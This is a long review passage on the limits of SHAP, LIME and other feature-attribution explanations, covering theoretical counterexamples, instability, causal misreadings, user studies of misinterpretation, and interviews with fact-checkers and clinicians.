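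They state the result in terms of a reader who must decide between two answers, for example "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. For a reader who sees only the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

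A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the input, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The problem the theorem describes therefore also occurs in trained models, at least for questions about small changes to one feature.

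The proof assumes features with many possible values, but a word is only present or absent, so text needs a separate argument. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) contains an example that can be restated for a three-word comment. The classifier scores the comment 1 if only the first word is present or only the second and third are, and 0 otherwise. The full comment scores 0, and all three words have a SHAP value of 0, but deleting the first word raises the score to 1. That word's SHAP value is 0 because its positive and negative effects across different versions of the comment cancel out.

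SHAP inevitably loses some information because it summarises many scores in a few numbers. A three-word comment has eight versions, depending on which words are kept, and SHAP reduces their eight scores to three attributions and a baseline. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, the scores can change in a way that leaves every Shapley value the same but changes which features are best to add first.

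An attribution of zero is especially easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Such values could also mean that the rule had effects that cancelled out.

A reader can use the scores to compare a case with the baseline. In the income example, +0.10 means that this applicant scores 0.10 above the average applicant. The sign could flip if the baseline included only approved applicants, so a reader must know the baseline to use the number. Bilodeau and colleagues found that two common baselines for Integrated Gradients gave different results in their tests, and that nothing indicated in advance which would suit a given task.

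Developers are in a better position, because if they know that a model is linear and its features are independent, they can recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. For other models, they can change the input and run the model again, which answers the applicant's question directly. Checking every possible change takes longer. For ten pixels of an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, provided that the model's output doesn't jump too abruptly.

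### Is this the cause?

A feature can help cause a model's prediction without helping to cause the outcome being predicted. LIME and SHAP scores are at best evidence about the prediction, and even that evidence is ambiguous when features are correlated.

In a hypothetical example, half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and live in rich postcodes, and the other half have low incomes and live in poor ones. The model uses only income, and gives a score of 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. How much of a high score should an explanation attribute to a rich postcode?

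The scores depend on how SHAP fills in missing features. Conditional SHAP averages over real applicants who share the known features. Knowing the postcode is then as good as knowing the income, so each gets half of the 0.50 difference from the average, or +0.25. Marginal SHAP fills in missing features from random applicants, and it gives income +0.50 and postcode 0.

Marginal SHAP has an advantage here because it attributes nothing to the postcode, which the model never uses. Bilodeau and colleagues credit Merrick and Taly, and Janzing and colleagues, with showing that the conditional version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. But marginal SHAP tests the model on people with high incomes in poor postcodes, who don't appear in the data. Suppose a second model used only the postcode and made the same decision about every real applicant. Marginal SHAP would attribute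 that model's decisions entirely to the postcode, and the two models' attributions would differ only because of applicants who don't exist.

Which version of SHAP to use depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which inputs the code uses should prefer the marginal version. Someone who suspects that decisions follow a characteristic that is not a direct input to the model may learn more from the conditional version. If a display is labelled only "SHAP", the reader cannot tell which version was used. Bilodeau and colleagues also mention simple cases, worked out by Kumar and colleagues, in which exact SHAP values disagree with human intuition.

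Neither version identifies causes in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that LIME and both versions of SHAP give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help the model correct another input. For instance, a skin sensor might read too high in a warm room, so a model that predicts fever might subtract part of the room temperature. Room temperature then gets an attribution, which correctly shows that the model uses it, but a nurse would be mistaken to take it for a symptom.

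*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces such failures to using the methods for questions they were never designed to answer, often with unreported settings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving users a card that lists, in plain language, which conclusions an explanation supports and which it doesn't, and works out an example for SHAP in medical diagnosis. A card would help against honest confusion, but it depends on the good faith of whoever writes it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the provider may have its own interests, and that a determined provider can make a biased model's attributions look innocent.

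### Is this feature relevant at all?

Even a reader who has given up on causes might expect a feature with a large attribution to matter more than one with none. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that SHAP doesn't guarantee this either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features. Here it is with rescaled numbers, as a model that predicts a patient's risk:

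| Patient | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Takes the drug, smokes | 40 |
| Takes the drug, doesn't smoke | 40 |
| No drug, smokes | 50 |
| No drug, doesn't smoke | 10 |

The patient in the first row takes the drug and smokes. If they take the drug, the score is 40 whether or not they smoke, so only the drug seems to matter.

SHAP gives the drug 0 and smoking +5. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, the average score is 35. Patients who take the drug average 40, and patients who smoke average 45. Adding the drug first raises the expected score from 35 to 40, but adding it after smoking lowers it from 45 to 40, so the two changes average to 0. Smoking raises the expected score by 10 if added first and by 0 if added second, for an average of +5.

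The critics define relevance using logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that lose this guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For this patient, the only such set contains just the drug, so smoking is irrelevant.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the ways the two measures can disagree: irrelevant features can get credit, relevant ones can get none, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Later papers extended the counterexamples to features with several values and to models whose output changes smoothly.

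These examples refute SHAP only if it ought to measure relevance in this sense. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, acknowledge the objection that two different measures need not agree, but reply that someone looking for the smallest set of changes that would alter a prediction never needs to change an irrelevant feature. SHAP's numbers do coherently explain why this patient scores 40 and not the average of 35, and smoking contributes to that difference because smokers score above average. But defending SHAP this way means giving up the everyday meaning of "important", which lay readers will assume when they read the bar chart.

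It is also unclear how often the problem arises. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that every combination of feature values is equally common, which is rarely true of real data, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such functions to future research. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries reported in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions drawn with SHAP. They are right about popularity, but a counterexample with four kinds of patient doesn't show that any particular discovery was wrong.

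The critics accept Shapley's averaging, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws entirely to v(S), the rule that assigns a value to each set of features. The proposed rule replaces the average prediction with 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the patient above, the drug then gets 1 and smoking gets 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also proposes changes to existing SHAP software that remove some of the limitations with almost no loss of speed.

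The numbers from the repaired method are never negative and always add up to 1, so readers can no longer tell from them which features raised the model's score and which lowered it. Checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction is also too slow for complex models, so the critics' tool, nuSHAP, checks this only on a sample of inputs.

### Would I get the same answer again?

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same comment can give different coefficients. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose the classifier's scores scatter by about 0.3 around LIME's formula, each word is missing from half of the altered copies, and all copies count equally. With 100 copies, chance alone typically shifts a coefficient by about 0.06, so two words with true coefficients of 0.12 and 0.08 will often swap ranks. With 5,000 copies, the typical shift is below 0.01 and they will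 rarely swap. The real shifts are larger because LIME gives some copies more weight than others. Fixing the random numbers makes every run identical, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it.

According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that nearly identical inputs can get very different post-hoc explanations even when the prediction stays the same. For example, two applicants with almost identical files could both be rejected but given different reasons.

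Switching methods also changes how features are ranked. SHAP and LIME put the two words of "sick performance" in opposite orders, and the disagreement can be larger on real data. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP and nuSHAP rankings using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top three features. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.41 or 0.42 for a spam filter and zero for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the irises but fair for the digits. In the *AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmark, no attribution method was best in all the settings tested, so a reader can't resolve a disagreement by trusting the method with the best reputation.

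Finally, a different model might have produced a different explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk. In the SHAP explanations, the main reason is prior convictions for one model (38 per cent) and age for the other (42 per cent). Even retraining the same kind of model can change the explanation. *Signal or noise?* studied neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. The networks all performed well and differed only in the random numbers used in training, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

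When repeated LIME runs give different explanations for the same prediction, at least one run is inaccurate, and using more copies will help. When two models have different attributions, both explanations may be faithful, because the models may reach the same prediction in different ways. It would then be wrong to read the defendant's display as a fact about the defendant, because it describes only one model. Developers can repeat the analysis with other settings and models and rely on the results that recur, but someone who receives one printed explanation can't. Even a result that recurs may not be relevant, since exact SHAP gives the patient's drug a value of 0 every time.

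### Was the decision wrong?

People who contest a decision need to show that it was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that reading algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject, which one can't assume laypeople have. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a perfect reader would have trouble. They asked what follows when an explanation conflicts with common sense.

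Their example comes from a dataset of German loan applications. A decision tree rejected someone who had asked for 1,344, and LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, as if asking for more would help. It would have: the model accepted the same applicant at 1,382. This looks like excellent grounds for an appeal. (The tree was a poor one, with an accuracy of 68 per cent on data in which approving everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time.)

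But the conflict doesn't show which decision was wrong. Perhaps the applicant deserved the smaller loan, or perhaps the model should have rejected both requests. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that if the reader's expectation is correct and LIME's formula fits closely enough, the model's probability estimate must be wrong somewhere near this applicant. They also proved that every decision nearby can still be right. Say a lender approves anyone with a probability of repayment above 0.50. An applicant's true probability is 0.60 and the model's estimate is 0.80. Near this applicant, the estimate falls as income rises, when it should rise. LIME accurately reports the model's mistaken direction, but approving the applicant is still the correct decision.

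Since most models have errors somewhere, evidence of an error near the applicant's case is weak grounds for overturning a decision. The same limit holds for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules. A variant of SHAP that Freiesleben and colleagues consider does worse. It relies heavily on predictions far from the applicant, so it can't reliably show even a nearby error. They didn't analyse standard SHAP separately. Evidence of a nearby error is useful to a developer, whose job is to fix the model rather than contest one decision.

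Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, of which 40 would approve the applicant and 60 would reject them. Either the 40 or the 60 are wrong, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant. The second is an error in the data, such as a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. To show that the error mattered, the applicant would need to see the data and run the model on corrected values. The third is evidence that was never given to the model, such as the handwritten notes and earlier drafts of a student accused of cheating. The researchers argue that European data protection law may already give people rights to all three, although training extra models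 and opening a model to queries would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets.

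## Experiments on whether people understand attribution displays

Readers can answer a question wrongly even when the attribution display contains the answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with students and online workers who know little about machine learning. People tend to feel that they understand a model better after seeing attributions, but the evidence that they can predict its output better is much weaker. Some also draw confident conclusions that the display doesn't support.

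### How researchers test comprehension

Besides forward simulation, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. With the toxicity classifier, researchers might test forward simulation by asking people whether it would flag a new comment containing "sick", and counterfactual simulation by showing them its output for "sick performance" with an explanation and asking what it would output for "sick excuse".

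Researchers can easily inflate scores on either test by accident. LIME's display usually includes the predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test item can read off the answer. People can also score well by ignoring the explanation and working out the correct label themselves, because a good model is usually correct too. To guard against both problems, Hase and Bansal never showed explanations of the items people were tested on, and they made sure the model was wrong on half of those items.

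Quiz questions test understanding more directly by asking whether a statement about the model follows from the display. They are good at catching one particular misreading, but the score depends heavily on the statement chosen. Researchers can also ask people to explain in their own words how the model works. This reveals people who predict well with a mistaken theory, but it underrates anyone who has learned a pattern and can't describe it. Someone also has to grade the answers, and graders can disagree. When Baer and colleagues had two people grade 200 short descriptions, the graders initially agreed on 173.

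Asking people how well they understand is easier than any of these methods but much less informative. Hase and Bansal's participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For the text model, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to performance. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted curves, 37 per cent of the people who saw the least accurate highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group had predicted its output barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with performance only among people who saw perfect highlights, and those correlations were modest, between 0.28 and 0.43.

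### Predicting a model from its explanations

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods on 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations or from seeing the examples a second time.

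For the income model, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from a starting average of about 71 per cent across all the students. For the film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, from a starting average of about 63 per cent. The income result was the only clear improvement among ten pairings of a method with a type of data. Even if none of the methods worked, ten comparisons would produce a result this strong about one time in eight, so the evidence for LIME on tables is encouraging but not firm. The result for text is also uncertain, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11.

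One of the reviews shows how LIME can mislead a reader. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, none with a weight above 0.04, and a starting value of 0.91. A reader would reasonably conclude that no word mattered much. But the prediction became negative when the researchers changed three of the words to give "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Students who had seen an explanation, whichever method had produced it, gave only 7 right answers out of 13. As with "sick performance", a plain sum of weights can miss how words interact.

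A display that combined material from four methods, including LIME, had no detectable effect on accuracy for either type of data, although students rated it among the best. For the film reviews, they gave LIME the highest average rating. The largest gain on counterfactual questions, nearly 10 points, came from a method that showed the most similar example the model had learned from and the features that made it similar.

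These students were more technical than most moderators or journalists. Hase and Bansal chose them because the explanations relied on probabilities and other quantitative ideas.

LIME's explanations may have been unfaithful as well as hard to read, and Baer and colleagues' experiment helps to separate the two problems. Their simulated AI checked one stretch of each curve for a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. They averaged 69 per cent correct when the highlights matched the right stretch perfectly, 62.5 per cent when the overlap was 85 per cent, 54 per cent when it was 70 per cent, and 52.5 per cent when it was 55 per cent.

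Scores were split around the average of 69 per cent. Of the 51 people who saw perfect highlights, 23 got at least 80 per cent right, while many of the others scored close to chance. At the two lower levels of highlight quality, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. Poor highlights seem to reduce the number of people who work out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Some of the successful participants misunderstood how the AI worked. Of the 23 who did well with perfect highlights, 12 named peaks or valleys when asked what the AI used, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. They may have learned to match shapes without noticing. A moderator reading words has far more information than someone looking at an abstract curve, which could make a display easier to use or easier to misread. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it can't show how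 much even the perfect ones helped.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People lowered their estimates after they had to write out an explanation of how one worked. The illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts such as the names of capitals, perhaps because people rarely have to explain a mechanism and so rarely find out that they can't.

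In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in readers of SHAP. Participants played private lenders on a loan platform. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a model that combined 100 decision trees. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed by how many percentage points. Participants could also load other requests or invent one and see its prediction. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call and recruited another 107 online, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Most people in both groups reported no practical knowledge of AI.

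Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. A 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of individual values and how features interact.

| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
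| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group's final ratings of their own understanding were lower than their ratings before they saw any SHAP values. Some of this drop is expected, since a poor mark on any hard test would lower people's confidence. The supervised group's drop after writing an explanation is better evidence for an illusion, because nobody had yet told them they were wrong. Nineteen of the 40 lowered their rating at that point. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the spreadsheet, and most noticed the gap in their understanding only when they saw their marks.

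Participants scored low on the eight-question test. Six questions asked for the range in which a prediction would fall, and two asked which of three requests was the riskiest or safest. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average, while the supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. People had learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question correctly than by guessing. Since everyone had seen SHAP values by then, it is unclear whether they learned from the attributions or from the predictions alone.

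The test showed people explanations of single cases and then asked about the model's overall behaviour. This was reasonable because people who use a display every day will form general beliefs about the model, whether or not the display justifies them. Six participants who thought aloud formed such beliefs. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a request that contradicted this.

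A similar illusion could also explain the favourable ratings in the small study by Abarca and colleagues. Of the 20 novices and experts, 16 generated and analysed a SHAP explanation in software that requires no programming, the lowest success rate of the five tasks. Participants on the whole strongly agreed that the explanations were accurate, although they didn't check them against the model in any of the tasks. The study shows that novices can operate such a tool, but participants didn't have to predict what the model would do, which Chromik and colleagues' participants struggled to do.

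### Reading more into a display than it contains

Overconfidence would matter less if people knew which questions a display cannot answer. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people know this, using 200 online workers in the UK, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for a home health service that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each kind, they judged one statement that the display showed to be true or false and another for which the right answer was "cannot infer" because the display did not give enough information.

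One of the displays was a bar chart in the style of LIME and SHAP. It showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. A participant might therefore have to judge whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk without being able to find the answer in the chart.

| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
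|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two measurements vary | 85% | below 39% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | below 39% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself (formula or decision tree) | 50% | below 39% |

Guessing on a three-way question would give the right answer a third of the time, so even the best result in the last column is poor. People who misread the bar chart were also more confident than people who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. The map and the bar chart fit this pattern, but the model itself was hard to understand and still misled more people than the counterfactual explanations did.

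The experiment is better evidence that people make this mistake than of how often they make it. People taking a quiz expect statements to be true or false, which may partly explain why participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, when it was the right answer four times. Many people also know that a high BMI is bad for health, and may have answered from that knowledge rather than from the chart. The errors did not come from a bad approximation, because the models were simple enough that their explanations were certain to be faithful. An ordinary SHAP chart for one prediction shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which rules out this mistake. It leaves other questions open, such as what would happen if the person's BMI changed, and readers may guess the answers just as confidently. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) proposes a dialogue system that corrects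 such misreadings.

### How coloured words distort the message

To read a text shaded by importance, a person only needs to know that darker words mattered more to the model, so it seems harder to misread than a chart. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the shading this way. They showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of colour from that of the word's other properties.

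Colour had by far the largest effect on importance ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important than shorter ones of the same shade, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word covers a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences, and they rose over the course of the session, perhaps because people needed time to learn what a dark red looked like.

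Participants' own opinions also affected their answers. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour justified, presumably because they would have relied on those words themselves. One participant gave a full stop only 3 out of 7, despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why it would matter. A classifier that relies on punctuation is faulty, but this participant discounted the evidence of the fault. This is a serious problem for using highlights to expose faulty models.

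Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, then with 60 new English speakers and Integrated Gradients attributions from a real model. Word length affected ratings in all three experiments. A word's position in its sentence affected them only in the German study, so that finding is much less dependable. Replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length.

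Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the word-length effect again with real SHAP values on Wikipedia sentences. They also found that the shading of one word affects how people read its neighbours. With random shades, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read "New York" as a unit, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, the neighbour that mattered was the word to the right within the same phrase, and it could raise or lower a word's perceived importance depending on that word's own shade. These effects varied too much for a designer to correct for them yet.

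These distortions could lead a moderator to overlook a short slur next to a long, harmless word of the same shade. None of the experiments tested whether that changes decisions about posts.

### Data scientists misread the displays too

In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a background in science or technology were somewhat better than others at understanding the information in the explanations, but not clearly better at recognizing what could not be concluded from it.

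Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven professional data scientists a dataset, a trained model and a tutorial on one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, a readable model with a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted errors of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age, and had split federal employees into three categories with different names.

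Four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age, and one noticed the duplicate categories. Three noticed that the data included education twice, which divides its importance between two features and makes each look minor. Ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but they didn't need a chart to see that. These counts combine both tools, so they don't give an error rate for SHAP alone.

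Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Even with the tutorial, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced polished charts, and they leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. Experience seems to help, since more experienced participants were less prone to this, but a technical job and a tutorial did not ensure that people understood the charts.

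### The observed misreadings

The table lists the misreadings from these experiments, including some that only a few participants showed.

| Misreading | Likely cause | Size of effect | Certainty and generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimating one's grasp of the model (Chromik and colleagues) | Simple numbers hide interactions between features | 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings by the end | Fairly certain, though low marks explain part of it; one loan task with educated lay readers |
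| Assuming that a feature always pushes the same way, or steadily more as it grows (Chromik and colleagues) | People generalise from explanations of single cases | Not measured | Tentative; six people thinking aloud |
| Inferring a direction from a chart that shows only importance (Xuan and colleagues) | The chart looks complete, and prior knowledge fills the gap | Fewer than 39% gave the right answer | Certain to occur, but the rate depends on the wording; simple models, not SHAP or LIME |
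| Seeing longer words as more important (Schuff and colleagues) | A larger coloured area | Small compared with the effect of colour | The best-supported of these, with repeats in two languages and with SHAP values |
| Judging a word by its neighbour's colour (Jacovi and colleagues) | People read phrases as units and compare adjacent shades | Small compared with the effect of colour | The influence is clear but its direction varies; English text only |
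| Substituting one's own view of which words matter (Schuff and colleagues) | It is easier than working out what the model used | Small compared with the effect of colour | Moderate; clear for emotional words in one English study, with similar comments from German participants |
| Describing the highlight instead of the pattern beneath it (Baer and colleagues) | The highlight shows where to look, not what to look for | 23 of 200 people | Exploratory; artificial curves and a simulated AI |
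| Taking a polished chart as a sign that the model is sound (Kaur and colleagues) | Trust in well-known tools | 1 to 4 of 11 people found each planted data error | Good evidence that it happens among data scientists; no separate rate for SHAP |

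## Interviews and workplace studies

Professionals who work with a classifier judge an explanation by whether it helps them do their job. Fact-checkers mostly ask for information that a list of word weights doesn't contain. Doctors tend to like SHAP's bar chart, including some who are unsure what the bars mean. A Taiwanese hospital gave its nurses SHAP explanations for six months. About half the nurses looked at the explanations regularly, but nobody tested whether they read them correctly.

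### What fact-checkers ask for

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a claim the participant had recently checked, the automated tools they used and what they wanted those tools to explain.

Fact-checkers publish their reasoning with their verdict and link to their sources so that readers can repeat the check. They expect much the same from a tool. Nine of the ten fact-checkers wanted to know the process behind its output, nine wanted to verify the output, and nine stressed that others should be able to replicate the work. Eight wanted an explanation of the tool's uncertainty.

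Suppose a politician says that crime has doubled since 2019. A classifier labels the claim false with 74 per cent confidence, and LIME gives the largest weight to "doubled". How much of what fact-checkers want does this output provide?

They want to know what the system looked at and how it got from there to a verdict. One American journalist followed a link from a claim-detection tool to an account of its method and found a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She would rather have known, for example, that a tool had searched an account's tweets from the last 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. The weight on "doubled" does not describe any such steps. If the classifier takes only the claim as input, it performed no such steps and used no crime figures, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could not include a source.

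Attributions come closest to meeting the demand for specific evidence. When a system reads retrieved documents along with the claim, attributions can highlight the sentences that influenced its verdict. Warren and colleagues think this could meet part of the need. A Polish fact-checker wanted something similar for video, with timestamps and screenshots of the moments that suggest manipulation, which she could check herself and show to her readers. But fact-checkers also need to know whether a source is reliable, and a heavily weighted sentence may come from an article that got the figures wrong. Fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as official statistics, while automated systems tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia.

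Some tools express uncertainty as a percentage, and several participants didn't know how to interpret it. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said that 70 per cent with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for instance that a key report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. LIME and SHAP can show which words in a claim lowered its score, but they can't show that reason because the scientist's record isn't in the claim's text.

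When evidence is missing, fact-checkers call an official or an academic, so it would help them to know what the system searched for and didn't find. Attributions cover only the inputs the model received, so if the police figures for 2019 are missing, the chart has no bar for them.

Replication is the hardest demand to meet with word weights. Three participants favoured free or open-source tools because readers could then run the same check. A reader with the same classifier and settings could reproduce the weight on "doubled", but that would only repeat the explanation without checking the claim about crime.

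Word weights are better suited to an earlier stage, finding claims to check. Six participants used tools that scan social media or live debates for such claims. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one of these tools picked out sentences with figures or words like "highest" and "lowest". LIME could confirm or correct a theory like that, because the theory is about which words affect the model's output. Yet most participants had little interest in how these tools worked, since a poor suggestion did them little harm. They cared more about explanations when they were deciding on a verdict, and by then their questions were about evidence.

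Participants disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to how the tool worked. Some would accept an unfaithful one if it was easy to follow and pass on to readers. The American journalist worried that a tool might invent its methodology. Her worry seems justified by journalism's own standard of replicability, since readers can't replicate steps the tool didn't take.

Ten people can't represent all fact-checkers, although the last two interviews produced no new themes. A more serious limit is that participants described explanations they would like to have, and Warren and colleagues did not build any to test whether they improved fact-checkers' verdicts.

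### What the tools display

The detection tools these fact-checkers used in mid-2024 gave a verdict, often with a percentage. For example, a user of Hive Moderation, DeepFake-O-Meter or TrueMedia.org might read that a file was likely to contain AI-generated content, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Five participants described checking one tool's verdict against others, in some cases by running the same image or video through several. Agreement between tools is some evidence that a verdict is right, but tools trained on similar data may share the same faults.

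Journalists also use tools that write answers in sentences. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), on Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, describes a journalist who had access to Google's NotebookLM and an in-house service called Valgvenn, and received training in assessing their output critically. A journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet used its AI tools to find out where the parties stood. A written answer doesn't come with a single score that LIME or SHAP could divide among the words of a claim. The obvious way to check the answer is to read the cited source, as the American journalist told Warren and colleagues she would.

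*MoMoE* (2025) proposes explanations for content moderators written by a language model. In its research prototype, several specialised models vote on a Reddit comment, and GPT-4o turns the record of their votes and confidence into a three-level explanation. The moderator first sees a line such as "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus", and can then open the key points and the full record. The researchers checked 120 explanations, and all of them matched the record. But the record contains only each model's vote and confidence, so an explanation that matches it can't show which words led to the votes.

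A company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed in or before 2019 already used word highlights in its moderation tool for flagging malicious reviews, and computed them with Integrated Gradients. This older tool and one prototype are not enough to show whether moderators on large platforms today see a score, a policy label, highlighted words or written reasons.

### Clinicians and engineers who saw SHAP

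Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed a SHAP bar chart to twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 looked at the same patient, for whom a prototype had predicted the risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure from seven blood values. They also saw a table of three counterfactual explanations and an if-then rule from Anchors that used two of the blood values.

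| Number of participants (of 15) who | SHAP bar chart | Counterfactual table | Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| said that it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| misunderstood or were unsure about part of it | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| spoke positively about what it showed of the model's accuracy | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Participants liked SHAP's bars and colours, which they could take in quickly, but SHAP also confused more of them than any other method. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and the axis labels and units puzzled several others. The interviewers had briefly introduced each method, and a little more explanation cleared up the confusion about labels. Doctors who see the chart without an interviewer to explain it might understand it less well.

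Some participants seem to have read too much into the chart. Nine saw it as informative about accuracy, but SHAP divides up a wrong prediction the same way as a right one. One cardiologist would have considered the chart when setting medication doses, although attributions can't show how a drug would affect the patient. Participants were more critical of the counterfactual table. A cardiologist pointed out that a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life", and warned that the table might lead someone to order an inappropriate blood transfusion. Perhaps bad advice was easier to spot in the table's explicit numbers than it would be in a row of bars.

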